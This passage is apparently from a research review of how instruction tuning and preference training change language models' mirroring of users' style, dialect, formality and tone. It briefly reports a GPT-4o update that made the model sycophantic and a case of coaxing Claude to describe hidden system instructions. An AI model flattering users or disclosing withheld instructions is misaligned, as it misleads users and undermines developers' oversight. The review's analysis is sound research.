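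The studies also asked the models for different things. All 15 of Mahapatra's prompts call for an expository essay, which is close to the style that tuned models adopt anyway, and Mahapatra argues that such prompts bring out the formal features. A base model asked for an essay will also tend to write like an essayist, so the two versions have less room to differ. Reinhart and colleagues gave their models film scripts and blogs to continue, where a habit of writing essays is much more conspicuous. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* doesn't show that tuning leaves style unchanged, and it doesn't measure responsiveness, because none of its prompts offers a style to imitate.

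### Separating habit from response

The random baseline in the dialogue experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it uses lines that people wrote and so leaves out the model's own habits. A better control keeps the reply and changes the message, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-4o:

responsiveness = score of a reply against its own user's message − average score of the same reply against other users' messages

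The second term measures how well the model's habits suit the users in that collection. The rest is specific to the user the model was answering, though some of it may come from a shared topic.

On DailyDialog, Gemma 27B scored 0.566 before tuning and 0.493 after. Scoring its replies against other people's messages would help separate lost responsiveness from new habits. For example, if the base model's replies scored 0.530 on that comparison, its responsiveness would be the remaining 0.036. If the tuned model's replies scored 0.457, its responsiveness would also be 0.036, and new habits would explain the whole drop. If they scored 0.493, the tuned model would not be responding to the user's style at all, and lost responsiveness would explain about half the drop. Anyone could make this comparison with the released replies, without running a model.

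Eberstadt's analysis of grammar made the equivalent comparison. Tuned replies shared more grammar with any turn, which reflects the model's habits, but the extra overlap with the real previous turn was smaller, which means the replies were less responsive to it. Function words may behave differently, but this is the most direct evidence available that tuning does more than change a model's habits.

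Using odds, as Eberstadt did, also helps with the problem of limited room. In the invented example, a model that goes from 20% to 40% when the user writes a conjunction multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The same increase in odds takes a model that starts at 90% to only 96%, so it looks far less responsive in percentage points.

The most direct test would give the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model the same request written in two different styles. A model with a fixed style would give nearly the same reply both times, while one that adapts would change its reply with the user's style, even if its usual style were unlike either message.

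## Does preference training reward matching the user?

Nobody seems to have measured whether preference training makes a model match its user more or less, and the indirect evidence is mixed. People like a conversation more when they feel that the system talks as they do, so their ratings could teach a model to mirror. But the reward models that stand in for human raters favor standard English even when the user writes in another dialect, which would teach a model to use one style for everyone. The reward model evidence is closer to the training process, though most of it comes from machine-translated text. Developers also write rules about tone, which can cause or suppress mirroring regardless of what raters prefer.

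### What "instruct" models have been through

Blevins and colleagues tested the "instruct" versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which received both instruction tuning and preference training, according to the developers' reports.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes two training steps. The first is supervised finetuning, another name for instruction tuning. Meta selected some of the example answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. Meta went through several rounds, collecting new preference data from the best models of earlier rounds. Human preferences therefore shaped the Llama models even during instruction tuning. The paper covers the generation that includes the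 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but the two smaller Llamas came out later.

According to Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma models first learned to imitate a larger instruction-tuned "teacher" model. Google then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a high reward. Some of the reward came from reward models trained on human feedback, and some from running code or checking answers to math problems. If the teacher had already been through preference training, the Gemma models could have picked up its style before their own reinforcement learning began.

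The fall in Gemma 27B's function-word score on DailyDialog is the combined effect of everything Google did after pretraining. Instruction tuning could account for all of it, or instruction tuning could have caused a larger fall that preference training then partly reversed.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

DPO pulls a model towards the answers that raters prefer while keeping it close to the model it started from. In theory, if training reaches its optimum, it changes the odds of writing answer A instead of answer B as follows:

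new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

Here *p* is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Meta used a β of 0.1 for Llama 3.

Suppose a model can reply equally accurately in the user's style or in a polished standard style, and it matches the user 20% of the time. If raters prefer the matching reply 55% of the time, preference training multiplies the odds of a matching reply by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4, and the model then matches the user 65% of the time. If raters instead prefer the polished reply 55% of the time, the matching rate falls to about 3%.

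Real training stops well short of this optimum, and raters also respond to accuracy and length. But the calculation shows that a preference too weak for raters to notice in themselves could considerably change a model's style in either direction, depending on what the raters like.

### Do people prefer to be matched?

The best evidence that they do comes from Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*. They collected 314 English conversations between 39 crowd workers and either GPT-4o or the tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Workers described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and asked about a topic such as the piano in the other half. The researchers instructed the model to match the worker's style in some conversations and to differ from it in others, and gave no style instruction in the rest.

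Afterwards, each worker rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the system's style was to their own. The two ratings correlated strongly, at 0.75 for the emotional conversations and 0.67 for the informational ones.

That correlation doesn't show that matching caused the liking. Workers' liking correlated about as strongly with their ratings of the system's empathy (0.74), and more strongly with their ratings of how engaging it was (0.80). Someone who enjoyed a conversation may give it high marks on every question. The correlations also pool the three kinds of instruction, so they can't show whether people like a model more when it tries to match them.

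Numaya and colleagues then had three outsiders read each of 96 conversations and rate them on the same questions. The outsiders' ratings of similarity had no significant correlation with how much the worker had liked the conversation (−0.19 for emotional conversations and 0.19 for informational ones). They didn't track the worker's own sense of similarity either. The outsiders disagreed a lot among themselves, so their averages are noisy and could hide a modest relationship.

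In one conversation about taxes, the worker rated the system's style 2 out of 5 for similarity, while the outsiders' ratings averaged 4.33. The worker started fairly formally, while the system wrote things like "Ah, taxes!" and "huh?". Later the worker became more casual too. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the worker noticed having to adjust, whereas the outsiders noticed the resulting resemblance.

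This gap between users and outsiders weakens the argument that preference training amplifies mirroring. A rater who compares two answers to somebody else's prompt is an outsider, so if only the user can tell that a reply suits them, such ratings will do little to reward matching. Using a language model as the rater may not help. When Numaya and colleagues had GPT-4o score style similarity, its scores correlated with the users' own at only 0.17 in both kinds of conversation.

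Earlier studies of purpose-built agents also found that users like to be matched. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) describes an experiment by Shamekhi and colleagues in which participants liked whichever agent shared their own style, so no single style worked best. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites studies in which users trusted a voice agent more when it matched their style, and multilingual users preferred a chatbot that mixed languages as they did.

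However, Finch and colleagues found that speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used their dialect than when it used standard English. Training on users' own ratings could therefore discourage some kinds of mirroring.

Feedback can make a model more sycophantic. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had this effect, which OpenAI blamed on the way it had weighted its feedback signals (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *SpecEval*). But a model can flatter a user in any style, so the episode is weak evidence about mirroring.

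### What reward models prefer

If preference training rewards matching, a reward model should score a reply higher when it is in the user's variety of English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this on 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts with candidate replies from RewardBench, a standard test collection for reward models. They used a program to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They then compared each model's scores for the translated replies and the standard English originals.

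The table gives the advantage of the standard English reply as an effect size (Cohen's *d*, the average difference in score divided by its typical variation). The averages are calculated from the published figures for the 17 models.

| Language of the prompt | Models favoring the standard English reply | Range of effect sizes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American Language | 17 of 17 | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 |
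| Standard English | 17 of 17 | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 |

All 17 reward models favored standard English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Those prompts slightly weakened the preference in 13 models, left it unchanged in two and slightly strengthened it in two. A reward for matching the user would have reversed the preference on those prompts.

The midpoint of these two averages, about 0.59, roughly measures a fixed preference for standard English, and half the difference between them, about 0.03, roughly measures the reward for matching the user. The split is inexact because each effect size has its own scale, but the fixed preference is clearly many times larger. A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer everyone in standard English, adjusting at most slightly to how the user writes.

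The main weakness is that the reward models may be giving the translations lower scores for awkwardness as well as for dialect. The program first changes grammar by rule, turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and then changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of African American Language had judged each grammar rule acceptable at least 91% of the time, but linguistics students who spoke it had rated the naturalness of the spelling program's output at only 3 out of 5.

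Results for human-written text are much less consistent. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which a person had rewritten African American Language in standard English. Six reward models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the original significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, so the test can't measure matching, and tweets are unlike the answers that reward models usually score. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that all reward models give lower scores to the dialect as people actually write it.

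These results don't establish a general claim about mirroring, for two reasons. First, Mire and colleagues used the reward models to score existing texts and didn't train a language model with any of them, so the effect on a model's replies is an inference. Second, dialect is only one part of style. A reward model could penalize a reply in dialect and still favor a short, chatty answer to a short, chatty question.

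### Models released after every stage

Researchers can seldom compare a model before and after preference training, because most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives Llama 3 as an example. The Allen Institute for AI releases them for its OLMo models and Tülu 3. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 was trained with supervised finetuning, then DPO on synthetic preferences, and finally reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct, such as math answers.

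No published study appears to score mirroring at each of these stages. Several studies measure how uniform or predictable a model's writing becomes, which is relevant to whether each stage gives the model a style of its own.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured how predictable one model's stories were to another. Supervised finetuning made OLMo 2's stories 9.2% more predictable to the base version of Mistral, a model from a different family. Compared with before finetuning, the stories were 7.0% more predictable after preference training with DPO and 7.7% more predictable in the final model. Zephyr, another open chat model, showed the same pattern, with increases of 24.9% after finetuning and 24.0% after DPO. By this measure, nearly all of the shift towards a predictable style happens in supervised finetuning, and preference training merely preserves it.

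Preference training plays a larger role in the study's other measure, which tracks how familiar a family's writing is to that family's own trained model (lower means more familiar). OLMo 2's score fell from 0.434 as a base model to −0.121 after finetuning and −0.567 after DPO. DPO seems to have moved the model further into a style particular to OLMo without making its writing more predictable outside that family.

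*Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a model has at each point in a story. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, finetuning cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion model, finetuning cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. So the stage that narrows output more can differ between two sizes of the same model family.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared human stories with model-written fiction from each stage of training. Post-training as a whole moved the style away from human writing and made it vary much less from story to story. In the *New Yorker* part of the comparison, a measure of how unevenly themes are spread within stories was 0.104 for the human stories, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after finetuning, 0.081 after DPO and still 0.081 after the final reinforcement learning.

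The effect of preference training on specific habits is hard to predict. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviors that Tülu 3 learned from its finetuning data. DPO and the last training stage strengthened some of these behaviors and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them.

These results suggest that a model's house style starts in instruction tuning and that preference training can strengthen it. They don't show how well the model adapts to a user, since a model could be very predictable and still match each user's level of formality.

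The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run, because the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 starts from the same Llama 3.1 base model that Blevins and colleagues tested. Having the Tülu checkpoints continue the same dialogues would show how much mirroring changes at each training stage, though with the Allen Institute's training data instead of Meta's.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, including six trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Testing those six could show how rewards affect mirroring in a model that hasn't first been trained on example answers. However, most of their rewards are for math, code or following instructions, so they wouldn't be a clean test of how human preferences affect mirroring.

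Even these releases don't separate the stages perfectly. The example answers for OLMo 3's Instruct version come partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already put through preference training. A model that learns from their answers may absorb the style that OpenAI's raters liked before its own preference training starts.

A mirroring study also needs to prompt its base model carefully, because the model might copy the style of any examples in the prompt instead of the user's. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) put three worked examples before each prompt to get usable answers from the base versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. It did this with and without the examples' lists and bold type, because models pick up the formatting of examples as well as their content.

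### Written rules about tone

A chat product can also mirror its users because its developer told it to. The 12 February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, places as many default instructions as possible at the "guideline" level, where "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can override them (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A default tone set at this level would likewise yield to a user who writes casually, even without an explicit request.

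The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec keeps the guideline level and does not allow customization to override any principle above it (OpenAI, 2025). The document was still in force in March 2026, when OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* described it as part of the chain of command that models should follow.

Models don't always follow their developers' written specifications. Ahmed and colleagues wrote 920 prompts to test compliance with OpenAI's specification and had GPT-4.1 judge its own answers, about 76% of which it rated compliant. The researchers deliberately included prompts likely to cause failures, so compliance in ordinary use may be higher. They also note that developers increasingly use such written statements as reward signals. Preference training can therefore teach a model a rule about tone even if no human rater cares about tone.

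Anthropic's rules are more specific. They appear in the system prompts it publishes, which are standing instructions that its Claude apps add to conversations. *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) allows emoji if the user asks for them or if "the person's message immediately prior contains an emoji". It allows swearing only if users ask for it or "curse a lot themselves", and then sparingly. Anthropic marks changed passages, and it has not marked either rule as new since the November 2025 version. The table compares the Opus 4.5 prompt with two later ones, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

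| Model and date of prompt | Emoji rule in the tone section | Swearing tied to the user's swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 18 January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | No | Yes |

A rule like the one for emoji can produce a high coordination score even if training contributes nothing. Suppose 10% of users' messages contain an emoji, and the model uses one in 30% of its replies to those messages and never otherwise. Its overall rate is 3%, so its score is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. That is higher than ChatGPT's English score on any class of function words, even negation.

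Other instructions reduce mirroring. In the November 2026 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 generally not to quote or paraphrase the user's messages unless asked, because this can seem rude. A model that obeys will reuse fewer of the user's nouns and will probably score as using more new words. Anthropic also tells it to write plainly, in short, direct sentences, whoever the user is. The same prompt can therefore make the model mirror swearing more, but vocabulary and sentence length less.

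The published prompts don't include all the instructions a chat model receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that each is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that they don't apply to the API, which developers and researchers usually use to reach a model. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) got Claude Fable 5.1 to describe further instructions that depend on which features are switched on. Two chat products may therefore differ in mirroring more because of their hidden instructions than because of their training. Through the API, a researcher could run the same model with and without a published prompt and attribute any change in mirroring to the prompt.

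## Do formality, emotion and dialect follow the same pattern?

Informal language, British spelling and dialect mostly follow the pattern seen for function words in everyday dialogues. Models match them less after instruction tuning, and usually even less after preference training. Formal language is an exception, because tuned models still answer formal requests more formally. Size makes no consistent difference. The evidence on emotion is too weak to show whether models mirror it, and it doesn't compare training stages.

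These patterns describe what models do when they aren't asked to match the user's style. Tuned models can follow a user's dialect far more closely when asked to.

### The same request in two styles

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested matching after each stage of training, which nobody seems to have done for function words. They wrote 287 requests and produced versions of each in Standard American English, six other varieties of English, an informal register and a formal one. For example, one request in African American English includes the phrase "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", where the standard version has "keeps". They gave the requests to ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters whose developers had released a version from every stage after pretraining. They didn't ask the models to match.

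Their main score, the convergence ratio, compares two differences:

(feature rate in replies to the variety − feature rate in replies to the standard version) / (feature rate in requests in the variety − feature rate in the standard requests)

Suppose a dialect feature appears in 60% of the places where it could in the dialect requests, and in none in the standard requests. If it appears in 6% of such places in the replies to the dialect requests, and in none in the other replies, the ratio is 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ as much as the requests do. Runs of four or more words copied from the request are excluded. If the model uses a feature equally often with all users, that use cancels out, so the ratio measures how much the model responds to the user's dialect.

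In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the ratio for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after instruction tuning and 0.058 after preference training. Instruction tuning removed about 30% of the base model's matching, and preference training removed another 36%. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, left the ratio almost unchanged at 0.060. Preference training reduced the matching of informal register in all ten models and of British spelling in nine.

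The total fall in informal matching is harder to measure because it depends on how the researchers prompt the base model. When Kou and colleagues used a chat template (the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's) for the base model too, matching for the same OLMo 2 model fell from 0.413 to 0.009, or 98%. Their table of all the models gives that base model only 0.023, which would make the fall about 60%. The comparison before and after preference training doesn't have this problem because both versions used the template.

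After preference training, the same OLMo 2 model still becomes more formal when the user is formal, with a ratio of 0.141, but it hardly becomes more casual when the user is casual. The ratio subtracts the replies to the standard version, so a default formal style can't explain the 0.141.

Dialect matching was already low in the base version of this model, at 0.022 for features of African American English and 0.051 for Singlish (Colloquial Singapore English) vocabulary. Both fell to near zero after instruction tuning. The base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatized ones. Kou and colleagues had predicted that preference training would widen this gap, but it didn't. Training lowered the matching of every variety.

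### What preference training favors

Two models can both answer everyone in standard English even though training pushed them towards it in different ways. Kou and colleagues therefore also measured how each training stage changed the probability of two prepared replies with the same content, one in the user's dialect and one in standard English. Their "matching bonus" is positive if training favors the dialect reply more for a speaker of that dialect than for a speaker of standard English.

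For African American English, the bonus from preference training was negative in nine of the ten models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was −0.018 per token on a logarithmic scale. Over a 100-token reply, this means preference training cut the odds of the dialect reply, relative to the standard one, by about six times as much for the dialect speaker as it would have if it had treated both speakers alike. For British spelling, the bonus was not detectably negative in nine models.

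The base rates complicate this comparison, since a reply that was already likely has less room to become more so. After adjusting for base rates and length, preference training favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten models. This fits the preference for standard English that Mire and colleagues found in reward models. However, the ten separate estimates were not part of the original plan. The planned analysis gave positive results in nine models, but only two of those results were clearly above zero.

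Developers probably didn't intend this. Kou and colleagues found dialect in only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo 2's preference data and 0.64% of those in Tülu 3's. They also retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with added pairs in which the preferred reply was in African American English or Singlish. Adding 20,000 pairs (14% of the data) had no detectable effect on how much the model matched features that were absent from those pairs. Adding 60,000 (33%) increased this matching in all four training runs, by between 0.023 and 0.090.

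Retraining increased matching, but the models also put some dialect into their replies to speakers of standard English. They used the trained features at up to 9.5 times the user's rate in Singlish, but at less than half the user's rate in African American English. The researchers then designed training pairs that also penalized overshooting the user's rate and adding unwanted dialect. These pairs increased matching without a detectable rise in dialect for users of standard English, so the usual fall in matching after preference training depends on the training data and isn't inevitable.

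### Model size and generation

OLMo 2 gives the best comparison by size because Kou and colleagues tested four sizes of it, each of which was released at every stage. The table shows their convergence ratios.

| OLMo 2 model | British spelling, base | British spelling, after preference training | Informal register, base | Informal register, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.166 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.011 |
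| 7B | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| 13B | 0.179 | 0.045 | 0.131 | 0.002 |
| 32B | 0.196 | 0.091 | 0.062 | 0.020 |

Larger base models match British spelling more, but the differences are small and four models are too few to establish a trend. After preference training, matching no longer increases consistently with size. The 13-billion-parameter model matches least on both measures, and the 32-billion-parameter model matches most.

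In three pairs of trained models from other families, however, the larger model matched both spelling and informality less (Tülu 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 at 4 and 9 billion, and OLMo 3 at 7 billion against OLMo 3.1 at 32 billion). The differences in informality were 0.005 or smaller. Size therefore doesn't predict matching here any better than it does for function words, while training has a large effect, nearly always in the same direction.

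Spelling match also shows no clear trend across model generations. After preference training, OLMo 3 matched British spelling more than OLMo 2 did at 7 billion parameters (0.099 against 0.058), and the 8-billion Tülu 3 matched it more than the 7-billion Tülu 2 (0.085 against 0.051). Among Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ratio rose from 0.034 in version 2.5 to 0.061 in version 3, then fell to 0.047 in version 3.5.

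Kou and colleagues also tested five deployed chatbots. Their matching ratios were at most 0.053 for informal register and 0.009 for African American English, but ranged from 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling. The chatbots also partly answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin, with ratios from 0.116 to 0.502, while no trained open model exceeded 0.046. The chatbots may treat Pidgin as a separate language and answer in it as they would answer French in French, but this is a guess.

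### Formality when the model is asked to match

Some models have scored high on formality matching elsewhere, but they were told to adapt their style, so their scores don't contradict these low ratios. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had five models talk to simulated users, all played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and each given a detailed personality and preferred conversational style. The instructions told each model to be as likable as possible and to adapt its communication style to the user's preferences.

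After each reply, the simulated user scored it from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including how well it matched the user's formality. In one scoring example, the user says they just watched *The 40-Year-Old Virgin* and adds "lmao". A reply that begins "Haha, that movie is on another level!" and jokes about a scene earns a 5. One that begins "I understand you enjoyed watching The 40-Year-Old Virgin" earns a 2. The reply "Yes, that movie is really funny. Which scene did you like most?" earns a 1.

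The last two replies seem to be in the wrong order, since the one scored 1 is more casual than the one scored 2. The scoring instructions also penalize generic replies, so the formality score partly measures how personal or lively a reply is.

| Model | Formality matching (1 to 5) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.04 | ±0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.81 | ±0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.46 | ±0.21 |
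| DeepSeek R1 | 3.34 | ±0.26 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.45 | ±0.31 |

We can't tell from these scores whether larger models do better, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of the top three, and the other two come from different companies. In the only comparison between generations, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.36 higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This comparison is uncertain because Rahman and colleagues saw the older model break character partway through some conversations, after which its scores fell more sharply. All five models were finished chat models, so the benchmark doesn't compare training stages either.

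The *LikeBench* scores show that good chat models can adjust their formality when told to adapt. A model with a high score could still answer everybody in the same register when it isn't told to adapt.

### Dialect by default and on request

The gap between default and requested behavior is clearest for dialect. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 produced features of African American English at 0.9% of the rate found in authentic text, but at 57% when Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's dialect. On the same request, Tülu 3 reached 59% and OLMo 3 reached 41%. The models could still write the dialect after preference training but seldom did so unasked.

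Earlier work had found that ChatGPT strongly defaults to standard English. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and asked it to reply, without asking it to match the variety. They counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The replies contained 78% as many of these features as the messages for Standard American English and 72% as many for Standard British English. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan, and between 2% and 4% for the other five varieties, including African American English.

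The British figure overstates how much GPT-3.5 adapted. Eight of the nine British features it retained are also grammatical in American English, so it could have retained them by writing the same way to everyone. Spelling is a better test because British and American spelling differ. About 45% of the British messages contained distinctively British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did.

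Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only when it was told to imitate the user's style, so their results don't show whether it matched dialect more than GPT-3.5 did by default. When both models were given that instruction, native speakers rated GPT-4's replies as 20% less formal than GPT-3.5's and 10% better at showing an understanding of the message, but 18% more stereotyping. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size or of a stage of training.

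Users also don't necessarily want closer imitation. One speaker of African American English told the researchers that the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect was somewhat disturbing, and a Singaporean called one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy". In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared two versions of an assistant's reply. One version kept features that suit a user's messages, such as "like" as a filler, and the other left out features that seemed wrong for an assistant. The speakers preferred the more restrained version in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dialect. People may therefore want an assistant to write in their dialect without copying every feature of how they use it.

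### Emotion and politeness

Matching someone's emotion is a different task from matching their spelling, because a good reply to an angry customer usually isn't angry. *LikeBench*'s separate score for emotional adaptation rewards both empathy and shared excitement over good news, so a high score doesn't always mean the model mirrored the user's mood.

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Does Not*, reports that GPT-4 often answers negative prompts more positively, an effect he calls "emotional rebound". He wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions and collected one answer to each of the 156 prompts, without asking the model to match their tone. GPT-4 also rated its own answers, as follows.

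| Wording of the prompt | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| Neutral | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| Negative | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

GPT-4 appears to follow positive prompts but not negative ones. However, the rating instructions asked whether each answer took "an overall affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question", which measures agreement rather than emotion. One of the negative prompts calls it "dubious to say that coffee improves concentration" and asks GPT-4 whether it agrees. An answer that coffee does help would count as positive even if its tone were flat. Some of the "rebound" may just be GPT-4 correcting a doubtful premise.

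The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The percentages in the table imply 6 negative answers to the 52 negative prompts, but the text gives 14. They imply 13 negative answers overall, but the reported total is 21. Bardol says that the effect of tone disappears on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, but his table for those topics shows negative answers to 67% of the negative prompts and none of the positive ones, which would be strong matching.

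The study therefore gives little reason to think that GPT-4 mirrors or counteracts emotion. Bardol suggests that reward models favor comforting answers to distressed users, but he tested only one finished model. A better test would give the base and tuned versions of a model the same question in calm and upset wording, and have people rate the emotion in the replies.

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares how the politeness of a prompt affects a base model and its chat version, but the comparison measures accuracy rather than the tone of the reply. The paper uses instructions at eight levels of politeness to introduce multiple-choice questions and other tasks. From the politest level to the rudest, the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 55.1 to 28.4 points on a standard English test, while the base version fell from 54.7 to 51.2.

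Yin and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and preference training together account for most of the model's sensitivity to politeness. Most of the chat model's drop comes at the rudest level, since it still scored 51.3 at the second-rudest. In a separate test of bias, it often refused to answer the rudest instructions. If it did the same here, the drop would reflect refusals, which are a strong reaction to rudeness but the opposite of being rude back. Tuning can make a model more sensitive to a user's tone without making it mirror that tone more.

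Summary length was the study's closest measure of style. In English, less polite instructions generally led to shorter summaries, but when the instructions were extremely rude, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote longer ones again, while GPT-4 did not. This difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could come from size, training or both.

Later work suggests that politeness may have no general effect. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, analyzed 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses in three languages, with prompts at five levels of politeness. They found that the effects depended on the language and the model. Their eight measures cover qualities such as clarity, depth and toxicity, but not the similarity between the user's tone and the model's.

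People don't always match politeness either. Yin and colleagues point out that Japanese shop staff nearly always use honorific language with customers, even those who speak casually. A chatbot that stays polite with a casual or rude user could be behaving much like a person in a service job, but the studies of tone don't include a human baseline for comparison.

### Matching words without matching tone

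A model can match a user's wording without matching their tone. Suppose a user types "this stupid printer doesn't work and nobody can tell me why", and the model answers "I'm sorry it isn't printing. Let's check the cable first, which may not be fully plugged in." The reply uses negation, as the user did, so it counts towards a high coordination score on that word class. But the reply is calm and polite, while the user's message is angry.

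This sort of reply seems common, since negation was the function-word class that ChatGPT mirrored most in the logs Blevins studied. The deployed chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested also mirrored British spelling more than informality. Similarly, the dialect features that survived in GPT-3.5's replies were often single words repeated from the message. For example, when a Kenyan writer mentioned "nyawa-choma" (grilled meat), GPT-3.5 repeated the term with a corrected spelling in an otherwise standard sentence.

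No study described here scored both wording and emotional tone in the same replies, so it is unknown how often a reply matches the user in one but not the other. A drop in function-word matching after tuning is weak evidence that a model has also stopped responding to its user's mood. Nor does a high function-word score show that the model sounds like its user.

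## How far differences in method limit the comparisons

The studies of mirroring use different models, conversations, scores and baselines, so their results don't share a scale. Comparing ChatGPT's score in one study with an open model's score in another is therefore unreliable. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, especially between a base model and its tuned version.

Some of the studies address different questions. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users' and models' sentences became closer in complexity over a chat, not how close they were overall.

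| Study | Models and sizes | Training stage | Partner | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blevins and colleagues | 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, 1B to 70B | Base and tuned | Fixed lines from existing dialogues | Style-matching score | Original line, random line | Tuned models lower in two collections of three |
| Blevins | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, sizes unknown | Finished chat product | Real users | Coordination score | The users, two sets of human dialogues | Model 0.068, users 0.035 |
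| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o, size unknown | Finished chat product | Real users | Cosine similarity of function-word rates | Turns from strangers' conversations | Model 0.068, users 0.037 |
| Kandra and colleagues | GPT-4o, size unknown | Finished chat model | Another copy of GPT-4o | Reuse of grammatical rules | Unrelated conversations, telephone calls | About as much as people |
| Kou and colleagues | 10 open model lines, 1B to 32B | Every released stage | One written request | Convergence ratio | Reply to the standard version of the request | Informal matching near zero after preference training |
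| Rahman and colleagues | 5 chat models, the top three of unknown size | Finished chat models | Simulated user | Rating from 1 to 5 | None | 2.45 to 4.04 for formality |
| Wang and colleagues | 25 models pooled | Not separated | Real users | Change in the complexity gap | The same turns, shuffled | No convergence on any single measure |

The close match between two of the rows is a coincidence. Blevins reports 0.068 for the model, as do Chen and colleagues, and their figures for users are almost the same. But Blevins's 0.068 is a difference between two probabilities, while Chen and colleagues' is a difference between two cosine similarities. Neither can be converted into the other, or into the style-matching scores of around 0.5 that the open models received.

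### Playing a character and answering as an assistant

The models that Blevins and colleagues tested played characters, not assistants, and the role affects how long a natural reply is. A hotel guest who hears "when shall I bring it here?" can answer in three words. An assistant may need a paragraph to answer a question of the same length. The same model could therefore match its partner's length well in one role and badly in the other, even if it adapts equally readily in both.

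Role also affects how people adapt to each other. Wang and colleagues studied MUNDEX, a German collection in which one person explains a board game to another. The explainers started with more complex sentences than their listeners and gradually simplified them. In Hazumi, a Japanese collection, the person leading the conversation instead moved towards more complex sentences. The researchers suspect this happens because one speaker knows more about the subject. If so, small talk between people may be the wrong baseline for a model that often explains things.

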